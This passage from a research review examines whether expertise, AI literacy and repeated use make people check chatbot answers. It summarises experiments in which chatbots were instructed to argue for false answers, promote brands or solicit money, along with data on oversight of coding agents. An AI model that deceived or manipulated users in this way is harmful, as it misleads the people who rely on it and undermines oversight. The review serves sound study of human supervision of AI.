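| Chen and colleagues (tutors) | Yes, but mixed with a general readiness to disagree | Only indirectly: both groups spent about the same time on each judgement |
| Dratsch and colleagues (mammograms) | Yes, but mixed with deference to the AI | No: the task was to read every image |
| Kim and colleagues (brain scans) | Yes, for false alarms | Only indirectly: reading times fell in every group |
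| *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* | Yes, separately from whether residents acted on it | No |
| Degachi and colleagues (coffee and the heart) | Only through three true-or-false questions | Yes: logged visits to sources |
| Wolczynski and colleagues (personal finance) | No: the advice was always sound | No: they measured acceptance |
| Microsoft's diagnosis study | No: it measured how well doctors and the AI solved cases | No |

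We can write the chance of catching an error as *a* + (1 − *a*) × *l* × *d*, where *a* is the chance that the error looks wrong at first sight, *l* is the chance that the user checks an answer that looks fine, and *d* is the chance that a check exposes the error. Domain expertise should raise *a* and *d*. If the hypothesis is right, a creator's name lowers *l*.

Some invented numbers show how these factors interact. Suppose a subtle error looks wrong to the dietitian 10% of the time, he checks 20% of the answers that look fine, and a check exposes the error 95% of the time. He then catches about 27% of such errors. If seeing the writer's name makes him check half as often, he catches about 19%. Suppose a follower with no training never notices such an error at first sight, checks 20% of answers, and understands what she finds half of the time. She then catches 10%.

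In this example, the dietitian catches almost a third fewer errors when the writer's name is attached, but still nearly twice as many as the follower. An experiment that only compared experts with novices would correctly show that expertise protects people, but it would miss this loss. The comparison proposed earlier, with and without the creator's name, would measure it. Of the studies in the table, only Degachi's directly recorded whether people looked anything up, and its participants weren't experts in the subject.

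## Does understanding AI make people check more?

The dietitian may check an answer that looks fine if they know that language models make things up. The evidence that AI literacy has this effect is mixed. People who rate their own AI literacy highly don't clearly check more. Training has changed what people do, but we don't know how long the change lasts.

### Less trust and more reliance

In Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang (2026), *Personalized to Persuade*, 407 British adults approved or rejected a budget for a fictional city. The budget followed experts' advice to set money aside for the risks of a new flood barrier, which would leave less for other public services. Participants also rated their confidence in the experts. They then talked to an AI assistant that argued the experts had exaggerated the risks, and decided on the budget again.

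Some participants got an assistant that used praise and emojis, and some got one that explained things in terms of their own job, studies or hobbies. Neither feature detectably changed people's decisions. With every version, more than half of those who had approved the budget turned against it. Only 9.5% of those who had rejected it switched to approving it.

Participants also rated their familiarity with seven AI-related items, as a measure of AI literacy. Those with higher ratings trusted the assistant's competence less (a standardised coefficient of −0.137) but were more likely to end up rejecting the budget (0.176), which the researchers counted as reliance. Their confidence in the experts didn't fall detectably further than other participants' (p = 0.22).

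People who trusted the assistant's competence more were still more likely to follow it (0.209). Multiplying −0.137 by 0.209 suggests that lower trust reduced reliance by about 0.03 among people who rated themselves as AI-literate, but something else apparently increased their reliance by much more.

People may have judged the arguments separately from the assistant. Someone who knows nothing about flood barriers can find a particular objection convincing without having a high opinion of whoever made it. People may also use the trust scale differently, with experienced users giving lower ratings to answers they would still act on. Participants also risked little by following the assistant, because the city didn't exist.

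People may also know that chatbots make mistakes but not apply this to the answer in front of them. *Learn, Explore and Reflect by Chatting* (2025) describes interviews with users of a chatbot that gave voting advice. Most of them knew something about the limits of such chatbots, but few questioned what this one told them. One interviewee had a negative view of AI and had never used a language model, but trusted the chatbot because it seemed competent.

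The flood experiment can't show that literate people made worse decisions. Neither the experts nor the assistant had the right answer, and both gave opinions that nobody could check by looking them up. The experiment also had no group that reconsidered the budget without talking to an assistant, so people who rated themselves as literate may have been more willing to reject the budget when they reconsidered it, whether or not they talked to one.

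### Who opens another page

The same team's other experiment is closer to the dietitian's situation, because its questions had right answers and the researchers recorded who looked for them. In *The Decision to Verify* (Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne, 2026), 199 people answered six multiple-choice questions, such as which South American country has the most plant biodiversity after Brazil. A chatbot suggested an answer to each question, and three of the suggestions were wrong. A browser extension logged the pages people visited.

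The table shows how self-rated chatbot literacy and general trust in chatbots were related to what people did. A positive coefficient means the outcome was more likely.

| Outcome | Self-rated literacy | Trust in chatbots |
|---|---|---|
| Opened an ordinary web page | 0.58 (p = 0.20) | −2.72 (p < 0.001) |
| Opened another AI source | 0.39 (p = 0.32) | −1.18 (p = 0.003) |
| Answered correctly when the chatbot was wrong | 0.41 (p = 0.01) | −0.37 (p = 0.03) |
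| Answered correctly when the chatbot was right | −0.15 (p = 0.40) | 0.54 (p = 0.005) |

People who trusted chatbots checked less. The hypothesis about trusted names depends on such a link, but this result concerns trust in chatbots generally, not trust in a creator. AI literacy had no detectable relation to checking. The estimates were positive but imprecise, so people with higher AI literacy may have checked somewhat more.

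They did do better when the chatbot was wrong, but it isn't obvious how. They weren't detectably less likely to choose the chatbot's wrong answer (p = 0.37). They may have been better at finding the right option once they rejected the chatbot's. In the earlier formula, literacy might raise *d*, the chance that a check exposes the error, more than *l*, the chance that a person checks.

Opening more ordinary web pages didn't predict more correct answers either. The researchers had chosen questions for which several sources gave misleading answers, so a person could easily open a page and still make the same mistake. A dietitian who can consult a reliable guideline should benefit more from each check.

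### People who know less about AI are more open to it

*Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity* (Tully, Longoni and Appel, 2025) reports seven studies which found that people who know less about AI are typically more receptive to it. Six of the studies tested AI literacy with a quiz of 17 or 25 questions instead of asking people to rate their own knowledge, and the other compared 27 countries using data on AI skills, education and jobs. When the researchers asked 301 people online to predict the result, 64% expected the opposite.

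Tully and colleagues attribute this to AI seeming magical to people who don't understand how it works. They may feel awe when a program writes a moving poem, whereas someone who knows about training data is less impressed. People who scored higher on the quiz actually thought AI was more capable and more ethical, and feared it less. In one study the relationship reversed for tasks that don't seem to need human qualities, with people who understood AI better being keener to use it.

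Receptivity here means how inclined people are to use AI, before they have an answer to scrutinize. A computer scientist might seldom use a chatbot but accept whatever it says when she does, while a nurse who finds it marvellous might use it all day and look up every dose. Less receptive people see fewer wrong answers, but their reluctance doesn't make them better at catching the ones they see.

For chatbots, even the result about receptivity is uncertain. Inouzhe Valdes (2026), in *AI Receptivity or AI Adoption Breadth?*, reanalysed the one study that asked people about their past use of real products. People who scored lower on the quiz were clearly more likely to have tried tools such as image generators and AI health apps. The relationship was weaker for writing assistants like ChatGPT. It was significant with the control variables that Tully and colleagues had used (p = 0.01), but not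 with another set (p = 0.39).

The idea of magic may be more relevant to creator-linked chatbots than the result about receptivity. A chatbot that tells the nutrition writer's jokes in her brisk tone seems to have a personality, the kind of trait Tully and colleagues expect to impress people who know little about AI. The American Marketing Association's *Those Who Know Less About AI Are More Likely to Adopt It* (2025) warns that emphasising AI's magic may make consumers overestimate what it can do. A dietitian who knows how easily a model copies a tone has less reason to think the writer contributed to the answer. AI literacy could therefore weaken trust transfer even if it doesn't make people check chatbots more in general. But it might also lead the dietitian to find out which model the chatbot runs on and trust the chatbot because of that model instead.

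### Thinking one did better than one did

Chiara Longoni, who co-wrote the paper, has stressed that the quiz measured what people know rather than what they think they know. She says in The Capitol Forum's *Transcript of Conference Call* (2025) that the team has no data on whether people who know more about AI are also more modest about their knowledge.

*AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser* (Fernandes, Villa and colleagues, 2024) provides some evidence about people who *say* they know more about AI. In its first study, 246 Americans answered 20 logic questions from the Law School Admission Test using ChatGPT, which they had to message at least once per question. They got about 13 right, three more than a comparable population without AI, but overestimated their scores by four on average. A second study with 452 people, which paid participants for judging their own performance accurately,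 found the same pattern.

After the test, participants filled in a questionnaire about their AI literacy. Those who reported more technical knowledge were more confident in their answers but judged their scores less accurately. Someone who thinks he got 17 out of 20 has little reason to recheck his answers. Aalto University's *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance* warns that stopping after one prompt limits ChatGPT's usefulness more than people realise.

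The result doesn't show that learning about AI makes people overconfident. Some people rate themselves highly on everything, including their knowledge of AI and their score on a logic test. Participants also filled in the questionnaire just after working through 20 questions with ChatGPT, so those who felt it had gone well may have rated their AI literacy higher. To rule this out, researchers would need to test people's knowledge beforehand.

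Other studies also give reason to be wary of self-ratings. Researchers at Monash University developed a test of generative AI literacy and found that students overestimate how well they can use these tools, according to The Debrief's *Think Your Student Can Pass an AI Literacy Test?*. *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026) reports on a workshop about using language models critically. Afterwards, students handled a chatbot better during a science task, but their self-ratings hardly changed. The ratings also didn't predict how students used the chatbot or how well they did. If the researchers had relied on self-ratings alone, they might have concluded that the workshop had failed.

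### Physicians with twenty hours of training

The dietitian could take a course on AI. Qazi and colleagues (2025), in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, tested 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training in what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the output critically.

Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases, and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations as well as ordinary medical resources. For half of the physicians, the researchers had inserted errors into three of the six recommendations. Graders scored each physician's reasoning without knowing which group the physician was in.

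Physicians given sound recommendations scored 84.9% on average, and those given the flawed set scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The flawed set contained errors in only half of the cases, so the effect on those cases was probably about twice as large. The physicians' first choice of diagnosis was right 90.5% of the time with sound recommendations and 76.1% with the flawed set. If both groups did equally well on the cases without errors, physicians given the flawed set were still right in roughly 62% of the cases with errors.

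So the training didn't make physicians immune to bad advice, but it may still have helped. All 44 had taken the course, so we can't tell how untrained physicians would have done. The study also had no group without AI. Some of the physicians with sound advice presumably scored well because ChatGPT gave them the answer, which would widen the gap between the groups even if the bad advice misled nobody. With a baseline like the one in Chen and colleagues' study of tutors, the researchers could have separated the harm done by bad advice from the loss of good advice.

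A follow-up trial shows that training left room for improvement. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) gave 72 AI-trained physicians six cases with ChatGPT's recommendations, three of which again contained errors. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a rating of the recommendation's accuracy, shown with a traffic light. Three other language models supplied these ratings. This group scored 7.6 points higher than the other half (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

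Physicians learn in training that some answers will be wrong, but not which ones. The traffic light marked the answers to doubt, which probably made it easier to decide where to look. But the physicians may also have just trusted the traffic light, in which case they moved their reliance from one AI to three others. The researchers could test this by making some of the lights wrong.

### Fifteen minutes of playing a language model

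A much shorter course affected persuasion. In Fan, Ge and colleagues (2026), *Train Yourself as an LLM*, 274 Americans either watched a video about the history of AI or spent about 15 minutes on a tutorial in which they acted as a language model in training. Those who took the tutorial predicted the next word, imitated example answers and picked the better of two replies. They also learned how models use emotional appeals and personal details to persuade.

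Each participant then talked to one of three chatbots. One asked for a donation to Save the Children, one tried to get money from people for no particular cause, and one helped people choose a hotel while promoting "featured" ones. The tutorial reduced the odds of being persuaded by 42%, though the 95% confidence interval runs from 1% to 66%. In the group that watched the video, 32.4% of those asked for money for no cause agreed to pay. A 42% reduction in the odds would bring this to about 22%. Participants knew they would not lose real money.

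The tutorial also raised people's ratings of their own AI literacy, from 51.4 to 55.2 on a scale that goes up to 70. But the higher ratings didn't explain the resistance, and neither did trust in AI, which fell by similar amounts in both groups. People who took the tutorial and then used the hotel chatbot rated it as more truthful and more persuasive than other people did, but they were somewhat less likely to book the hotel it promoted. In the flood experiment, by contrast, people who rated themselves as AI-literate trusted the assistant less but followed it more. A trust rating can therefore overstate or understate how much people will follow a chatbot.

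People who had taken the tutorial also spent about a third longer with the hotel chatbot. They may have been comparing the hotels more carefully, but Fan and colleagues didn't record whether anyone checked a claim. The tutorial seems to have made people more resistant to the charity's appeal too, so they may have learned to refuse appeals more than to judge them. Fan and colleagues tested participants only straight after the tutorial, and they call for longer studies to find out whether the effect lasts.

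### Trying to break a chatbot

A sceptical user might test the chatbot instead of taking a course. Tolsdorf, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *How Probing for Problems and Bias Affects Perceptions of AI Chatbot Trustworthiness*, asked 254 people in the US to look for problematic or unfair answers and flag what they found. Over 551 conversations, participants often failed to find the problems they expected. Afterwards they rated the chatbot as more trustworthy, whether or not they had found anything wrong. Those who trusted it more to begin with flagged fewer problems.

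According to the University of Maryland's *Rethinking the “Charisma Trap” in Human-AI Interaction*, many participants treated a session of trick questions as a personal audit and took the absence of obvious mistakes as a sign that the chatbot was reliable. But a few good answers are weak evidence of reliability. If a chatbot gets one answer in 20 wrong, a user who asks ten randomly chosen questions has about a 60% chance of seeing no errors (0.95¹⁰). With a hundred questions, the chance falls below 1%, provided the user can recognise an error.

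This doesn't explain why trust also rose among people who did find problems. The researchers think trust builds quickly when a chatbot is helpful, and that people respond to its professional tone, its speed and the mere presence of citations. Ordinary use might raise trust in the same way, so probing may not be the cause. Tolsdorf and colleagues didn't report whether people went on to check the chatbot less.

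The dietitian would probably be a better tester than most of these people, because he knows which questions about kidney disease are hard and what the answers should be. But if he spends ten minutes asking the writer's chatbot about vitamins and finds nothing wrong, he may trust it more on kidney disease, even though he has learned almost nothing about how well it answers those questions.

### Why the findings point in different directions

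Confidence explains some of the disagreement. A self-rating mixes knowledge with confidence, and confident people may see less need to check. Yazan and colleagues suggest that the self-rated literate people in the flood experiment may have overrated their ability to judge the assistant's advice. This would fit Tully and colleagues' finding that people who score well on a quiz are less receptive to AI. But the two teams also measured different outcomes, so we can't attribute the whole difference to the kind of literacy they measured. It would help to give the same people a quiz and a self-rating, then record what they check.

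People who know about AI also tend to use it more. In *The Decision to Verify*, frequent users rated themselves as more literate (a correlation of 0.41) and trusted chatbots more (0.33). If literacy makes people warier but use makes them more comfortable, a simple comparison could show no effect of literacy. But heavier use can't fully explain the result of the flood experiment, because the researchers adjusted for how often people used chatbots.

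A third possible explanation is that AI-literate people know current models are usually right and save their checks for the answers most likely to be wrong. Suppose a chatbot gives 100 answers, five of which are wrong, and four of those five are among 20 answers about unusual cases. Someone who checks only those 20 can catch four errors, while someone who checks 40 answers at random can expect to catch two. A study that only counted checks would rank the second person higher, even though that person caught half as many errors.

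There is little evidence yet that people check the answers most likely to be wrong. In *The Decision to Verify*, people were more likely to open an ordinary web page when they thought a question was hard for the chatbot, but no more likely when its answer was wrong (p = 0.92). Thinking a question was hard also made them reject right answers. A useful study would find out whether people who do well on a *test* of AI literacy are better at guessing where a chatbot will fail. If the dietitian could do this, he would look up the figure for his kidney patient, which probably came from the general model, and leave the chatbot's summary of one of the writer's old posts unchecked.

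## Does vigilance fade with use, or is it low from the start?

In the most detailed experiments on repeated conversations with a chatbot, people relied on it heavily from the start, so they had little vigilance to lose. Their reliance fell only when they found out that it had been wrong, and users of a creator-linked chatbot may seldom find out. The dietitian might still check the chatbot's answers carefully in his first week and hardly at all by his third month. If so, a study of new users would overstate how well his expertise protects his patients.

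### Four ways scrutiny can fall

At least four processes can cause vigilance decay: lapses of attention, complacency, habituation and loss of skill. They take anything from minutes to months.

People watching for a rare signal start to miss it within half an hour. In *The Breakdown of Vigilance during Prolonged Visual Search*, Mackworth (1948) had people spend two hours watching a pointer move round a dial in small steps and report the occasional jump of twice the usual length. They missed about 16% of these in the first half-hour and about 26% in the second. The dietitian rarely keeps this kind of watch, because he asks the chatbot a question only when he has one. Lapses are a bigger problem for someone who supervises an AI system while it works for an hour.

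Complacency is a failure to monitor a machine that usually works. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"*, gave people several flight-simulation tasks at once while an automated system monitored the engine. After about 20 minutes, people whose system had stayed equally reliable noticed far fewer of its failures than people whose system had varied in reliability. When monitoring was their only task, people noticed failures very well in both conditions. So people could monitor the system, but they put their attention elsewhere when they had other tasks. The dietitian, who has a patient to think about, could easily do the same.

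Habituation is the weakening of a person's response to something they have seen many times. In *Tuning Out Security Warnings*, Vance and colleagues (2018) measured people's brain activity and eye movements over a working week and found that attention to security warnings fell with repetition but partly recovered between days. In a three-week field experiment, people also heeded such warnings less over time, though the decline was much smaller when the warnings' appearance kept changing. *The Transparency Trap* (2026) points out that AI disclaimers often appear under many answers regardless of topic or risk, which makes them easy to treat as background text. Readers may even take an admission of possible error as a sign that the system is honest.

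Loss of skill can take months. *Endoscopist Deskilling Risk after Exposure to Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Budzyń et al., 2025) studied experienced doctors in Poland who sometimes used AI to look for growths in the bowel. In colonoscopies done without AI, they found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, 28.4% of the time before the AI was introduced and 22.4% of the time afterwards. The study was observational, so other changes at the clinics may explain part of the fall.

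Rani, Danry and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation*, looked for a similar loss over four weeks. In each of three sessions, 67 people judged whether news items were real, discussed them with a chatbot, and then judged new items alone. Their accuracy on the new items fell by 15.3 percentage points from the first session to the last. But their accuracy at the start of a session fell by only 6.8 points, which could be chance (p = 0.13). This looks more like tiredness, or a habit of relying on the chatbot that wears off between sessions, than a lasting loss of skill.

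In the formula for catching errors, lapses and complacency mainly lower *l*, the chance that a user checks an answer that looks fine. Loss of skill lowers *a*, the chance that an error looks wrong at first sight, and *d*, the chance that a check exposes it. A dietitian who had let the chatbot do his calculations for a year could therefore check as often as before and catch fewer errors.

### Five conversations with the same adviser

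None of these processes can explain low scrutiny in a first conversation. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments that show how much people trust an assistant at first and what changes that trust.

Participants first answered 30 questions, half about physics and the rest about probability, logic and general knowledge. Each question had two possible answers, and participants rated their confidence in the one they chose. They then discussed five of the questions with an adviser, usually a language model instructed to argue for a particular answer whether or not it was true. Over the first four conversations, the adviser was always right, right half the time, or always wrong. In the fifth, it always disagreed with the participant.

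The table shows how many participants switched to the adviser's answer in the fifth conversation. Those who got feedback learned the correct answer after every conversation.

| Experiment and adviser | Feedback | Always right before | Right half the time | Always wrong before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: chatbot | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2: chatbot | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3: chatbot | Yes | 67% | Not tested | 21% |
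| 3: chatbot | No | 38% | Not tested | 48% |
| 4: chatbot | Yes | 90% | 55% | Not tested |
| 4: another person | Yes | 51% | 45% | Not tested |

In the first two experiments, the fifth question was one the participant felt unsure about. People followed the chatbot less if it had been wrong before, but only when they had received feedback. Without feedback, a chatbot that had argued for the wrong answer four times in a row still persuaded 89% of people.

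The third experiment, with 420 students, assigned feedback at random and made persuasion harder by using as the fifth question the one each participant had answered correctly with the most confidence (95% on average). The chatbot's record again mattered only when participants received feedback. Without feedback, a chatbot that had always been wrong was slightly more persuasive than one that had always been right, but the difference could easily be chance (p = 0.35).

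The 67% figure is an error rate, because the chatbot's last answer in this experiment was always wrong and everyone who followed it gave up a correct answer. Among people whose chatbot had been right until then, 67% made this mistake with feedback and 38% without. Feedback protected people from a bad chatbot, but it also made them more likely to follow a good chatbot's first error.

The dietitian has had this kind of feedback about the writer, because he could compare her work with trials he knew, but he has had none about her chatbot. If he credits the chatbot with her record, he starts out like the people in the third experiment who had watched the adviser get four answers right. Those people were the most likely to follow its advice when it was wrong.

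### High at the start

In the fourth experiment by Jones and colleagues, 83% of people who disagreed with the chatbot in their first conversation switched to its answer, compared with 50% when the adviser was another person. The researchers had expected people to distrust the chatbot until it proved reliable. After it had given four correct answers, 90% of those who disagreed switched, which wasn't a significant increase. In the first experiment, people who disagreed with a chatbot that was always wrong switched to its answer 56% of the time in the first conversation and 35% in the fourth, as they learned of its errors. In the second experiment, where they didn't learn of its errors, the rate showed no clear trend.

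A good record may still help the chatbot. It was defending a true answer in most of those first conversations but in only about half of the last ones, and true answers were easier to defend. When the researchers compared conversations in which the chatbot was equally likely to be right, a helpful record raised its success from 74% to 90% (p = 0.04). They hadn't planned this comparison, so it is weaker evidence than their main results.

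If people already believe an anonymous chatbot this readily, adding a creator's name can't make them believe it much more. The name might matter more later, by reducing how much trust people lose after an error, as a celebrity's likeness did for digital twins.

Participants without feedback noticed some of the errors. In the early conversations of the second experiment, they followed an always-wrong chatbot in 53% of disagreements and an always-right one in 83%. By the fifth conversation they followed both equally, although they estimated afterwards that the always-wrong chatbot had made more mistakes. It seems they could reject one answer without concluding that they should doubt the next. Similarly, a dietitian who spots an absurd potassium figure may correct it and keep relying on the chatbot as before.

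Even people who learned that the chatbot was unreliable didn't know why. Those who got feedback on a chatbot that was always wrong thought honest mistakes were about as likely a cause as instructions to mislead them, which were the real cause. A user who keeps catching a creator-linked chatbot in errors that favour one brand may therefore still think the errors are accidental.

### What expertise and effort predicted

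In the first three experiments, Jones and colleagues also gave participants a questionnaire on traits thought to make people easier to persuade. The clearest result was for need for cognition, a taste for effortful thinking. The adviser's success fell by about 4 percentage points for each standard deviation increase in this trait. This small effect just missed significance after the researchers corrected for the number of traits they had tested (p = 0.054). The matching result for changes in confidence remained significant after the same correction.

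Participants also rated their own expertise in physics, logic and probability. Those who claimed more expertise got more of the 30 questions right and were more confident, but they were no harder to persuade (p = 0.40 for the three subjects together). This fits Petty and Cacioppo's view that ability doesn't help people who aren't motivated to use it.

The study is a weak test of real expertise. Only 3% of the ratings were "advanced". The researchers also chose questions so that about half of each person's answers were right, which removed an expert's main advantage. An expert who accepted more good advice and less bad advice might also look no more resistant overall.

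Another result is more favorable to experts, because people who were confident in a correct answer were harder to mislead. The researchers estimate that a chatbot arguing for a false answer would mislead 82% of people who were 50% confident in the truth, and 60% of those who were 90% confident. A dietitian who uses a guideline every week has good reason to be confident about it. The students often didn't have good reason for their confidence, since 45% of the answers they gave with at least 90% confidence were wrong.

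The experiments measured reliance rather than scrutiny, because the researchers told participants not to look anything up. The students also earned nothing for correct answers, and each person had all five conversations in one sitting. The dietitian, by contrast, can check a guideline and has a patient to worry about. If he looks up the figure, he gets the feedback that half of these participants lacked.

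### Over days and weeks

Longer studies have mostly measured trust. In *Persuasion at First Sight?*, Ischen, Araujo and colleagues (2024) invited people in the Netherlands to ask a virtual assistant for a recipe on each of 15 weekdays. On the fifth, tenth and fifteenth days, the assistant also recommended a brand of lemonade. The 242 people in the final sample rated their trust in the assistant about the same each time (4.76, 4.74 and 4.81 out of 7), while their opinion of the lemonade rose from 4.55 to 4.91.

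People who trusted the assistant more than usual on the tenth day tended to like the brand more on the fifteenth. Trust on the fifth day didn't predict liking on the tenth, and trust never predicted a later rise in intention to buy. No comparison group used the assistant without the recommendations, so some of the rise in liking may reflect growing familiarity with the brand's name.

The number of conversations didn't predict trust either, but nearly everyone used the assistant nearly every day, so their usage hardly differed. The study would also have missed any jump in trust that came in the first few conversations and then levelled off, because the first trust rating was on the fifth day.

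In *Tailored to you* (2026), Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues at Google DeepMind had 992 people talk to a chatbot about relationships for 15 to 20 minutes on five consecutive days. With each session, people rated the chatbot as slightly more competent and useful, and reported being slightly more willing to take its advice. The increases per session were small (0.15, 0.12 and 0.08 standard deviations), but the increase in perceived competence adds up to about 0.6 standard deviations over the four sessions after the first. Ratings of competence and usefulness rose at about the same rate whether or not the chatbot used personal information about the user.

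Trust can grow over a week, at least when nobody tells users whether the answers are right. Relationship advice rarely proves clearly wrong by the next day. The study also included only people who completed all five sessions, and they may have liked the chatbot more than those who dropped out. Participants were tested for over-reliance, with the chatbot making some impossible suggestions, only after the last session, so we can't tell whether they would have accepted fewer bad suggestions on the first day.

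The participants also became less comfortable asking human experts for advice, except in the group whose chatbot used a questionnaire they had filled in beforehand. For a creator's followers, this could matter more than the small rise in trust, because a follower who stops asking a dietitian loses one of the few people who might tell her the chatbot was wrong.

Rising trust doesn't necessarily reduce checking. *Verification Without Distrust* (2026) surveyed 153 frequent chatbot users and found no association between how much they trusted chatbots and how much they said they checked (correlation 0.01, 95% confidence interval −0.15 to 0.17). In *The Decision to Verify*, by contrast, people who trusted chatbots more opened fewer web pages. That experiment logged what people did rather than asking them, so it deserves more weight on this point. But some people may check out of habit or because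 their work requires it, however much they trust the chatbot.

People can also become more demanding with experience. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) examines 1.26 million votes cast between May 2023 and August 2024 on a public site where people compare answers from two unnamed language models. It covers only models that stayed the same throughout. People's standards rose as they saw better models, and they judged the older ones more harshly. This is some evidence against the idea that people generally become less critical with use. But the voters were there to judge answers, and a reader who has become fussier about style may still accept a wrong protein figure in a well-written reply.

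People can also check each answer less without becoming more trusting. *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck* (2026) surveyed members of an academic institute three times over about six months, and suggests that AI shifts the bottleneck in people's work from producing material to verifying it. If a dietitian used to write five diet plans a week and now gets twenty from a chatbot, an hour of checking a week allows three minutes per plan instead of twelve.

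### Experienced users approve more and interrupt more

The best record of how people behave over hundreds of sessions comes from programmers who use coding agents, which are AI systems that can take actions such as editing files and running commands. Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic, asks the user to approve each action unless the user changes that setting.

According to Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), people with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often while it was working, in about 9% of turns (everything the agent does in response to one message) compared with 5% for new users. The rise in sessions without manual approval may therefore not mean that vigilance fades.

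Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, from approving every step to watching and intervening when something goes wrong. That is plausible, and clicking "approve" doesn't prove that a user read the command. The news site The Decoder was less impressed by the same data and wrote that experienced users don't intervene much more often.

There are reasons to agree with The Decoder. A user who approves each action can stop a bad one by refusing it, while a user who has turned approvals off has to interrupt, so interruptions would rise as users turned approvals off even if they stayed equally watchful. Many interruptions also have nothing to do with errors. Users made 32% of them to supply missing technical context or corrections, and 17% because the agent was slow, had hung or was doing too much.

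Experienced users may also give the agent longer jobs. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) found that a message from a user with expert knowledge of the task set off about 12 actions, and a novice's about five. If new and experienced users differ by the same amount, new users interrupt about once per 100 actions (5% of turns divided by 5 actions per turn) and experienced users about 0.75 times (9% divided by 12). This calculation is rough because expertise in a task isn't the same as long use of the product, but it shows that interruptions per turn can rise while interruptions per action fall.

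In the same report, when a session ran into trouble, such as a failed test, experts still reached a verified success 15% of the time, compared with 4% for novices. However, Claude rated each user's expertise from the transcript, partly by what the user asked it to verify and whether the user tended to correct it. People who supervise the agent well would score as experts for that reason alone, so the data can't show that knowing the subject made them supervise better.

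Neither report followed a fixed group of people from their first session to their last. Users who reach 750 sessions may have been more trusting, or more skilled, from the beginning. Programmers also get unusually good feedback, because a program that doesn't work often fails within minutes, while a dietitian who accepts a wrong protein figure sees no error message.

### When it pays to stop checking

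Someone may also stop checking after deciding it isn't worth the effort. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), people who use AI agents said they adjusted their oversight to the stakes, the time they had, their interest in the task and their confidence in the AI. Some also said they had paid less attention without noticing it at the time.

The following illustration uses invented numbers. Let *p* be the user's estimate of the chance that an answer is wrong, *d* the chance that a check exposes the error, *L* the loss from acting on it, and *c* the cost of a check. Checking is worthwhile when

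*p* × *d* × *L* > *c*

Suppose a wrong answer is 50 times as bad for the dietitian as the effort of a check, and he detects 80% of the errors in the answers he checks. He should then check whenever *p* is above 1 / (0.8 × 50), which is 2.5%.

The user doesn't know the chatbot's real error rate, so he estimates it from experience. Suppose he starts at one in ten and lowers his estimate to 1/(10 + *n*) after *n* answers in which he notices no error. After 30 answers his estimate is 1/40, or 2.5%, and checking is no longer worth the effort, so he becomes less vigilant without being tired or careless.

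Now suppose the chatbot carries the writer's name, and he gives it credit for her record by starting at 1/(100 + *n*). He is then counting the name as equivalent to 90 sound answers he has never seen. His first estimate is 1%, which is below 2.5%, so he never checks anything. A researcher would find no decline in his checking, because it was zero from the first day.

Expertise affects checking only when the writer's name is absent. A follower who can detect an error only 40% of the time checks only while *p* is above 5%, so without the name she stops after ten answers, while the dietitian checks 30. With the name, neither of them checks. This is the purest form of the hypothesis about experts, and it depends on how much credit the dietitian gives the name. If his estimate of *p* were 1/(20 + *n*), he would still check 20 answers.

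He can also stop checking too soon. If the chatbot is really wrong 5% of the time, he has a 4% chance of noticing an error in each answer he checks, and about a 29% chance of noticing none in 30 (0.96³⁰). He would then stop even though checking was still worthwhile. After that, he notices no errors because he isn't looking for them. If he keeps counting unchecked answers as sound, his estimate of the error rate is below 1% by the hundredth answer, although he has checked only 30.

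He would start checking again if wrong answers did more harm or checks took less effort. If the harm from a wrong answer were 300, as it might be for a kidney patient, the threshold would fall to about 0.83%, and he would check the first 20 answers despite the writer's name. If a link to the right page of the guideline cut the effort of a check from 2 to 0.5, he would check the first 60.

The rule also ignores what he learns from a check about later answers, and counts only its benefit for the current one. Someone who expects to ask a chatbot a thousand questions should check some of the early answers even when no single check seems worth it. Whenever he learns that the company has replaced the underlying model, he should set *n* back towards zero.

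### Feedback as a remedy

In both the illustration and the experiments by Jones and colleagues, users need to find out when the chatbot has been wrong. The participants who got feedback saw the correct answer right after every conversation, which is the best possible form of feedback. Hardly any chatbot users get that, but a designer could come closer to it by testing them.

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) proposes planting known errors in an agent's output to see whether the user catches them. A missed error would be direct evidence that the user's judgement had slipped. The paper also suggests training people to notice when their attention flags, and moving them between tasks, or between assisted and unassisted versions of the same task. Changing tasks should help with fatigue, and regular unassisted work may help preserve skill, but neither would show a user that an earlier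 answer was wrong.

Planted errors would be awkward in a creator-linked chatbot. It couldn't leave a false protein figure with somebody who might act on it, so it would have to reveal the error at once. If the dietitian missed it, he would suffer only some embarrassment. He would still learn from the test how often he misses such errors, which he has no other easy way to find out. But the nutrition writer may not want her followers to see false figures under her name, even for a minute.

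Who corrects a chatbot's mistake may also affect how much people trust the chatbot afterward. In *Correct Yourself, Keep My Trust*, Sen and Lee (2026) had 120 people chat with a friendly chatbot called Drew, which made a false health claim, such as that spinach is an exceptionally good source of iron. Later, either Drew, an expert chatbot or a web page corrected the claim. All three corrections reduced belief in the claim about equally. But people rated Drew's trustworthiness at 5.59 out of 7 when Drew made the correction, compared with 4.79 when the expert chatbot did and 4.76 when the web page did.

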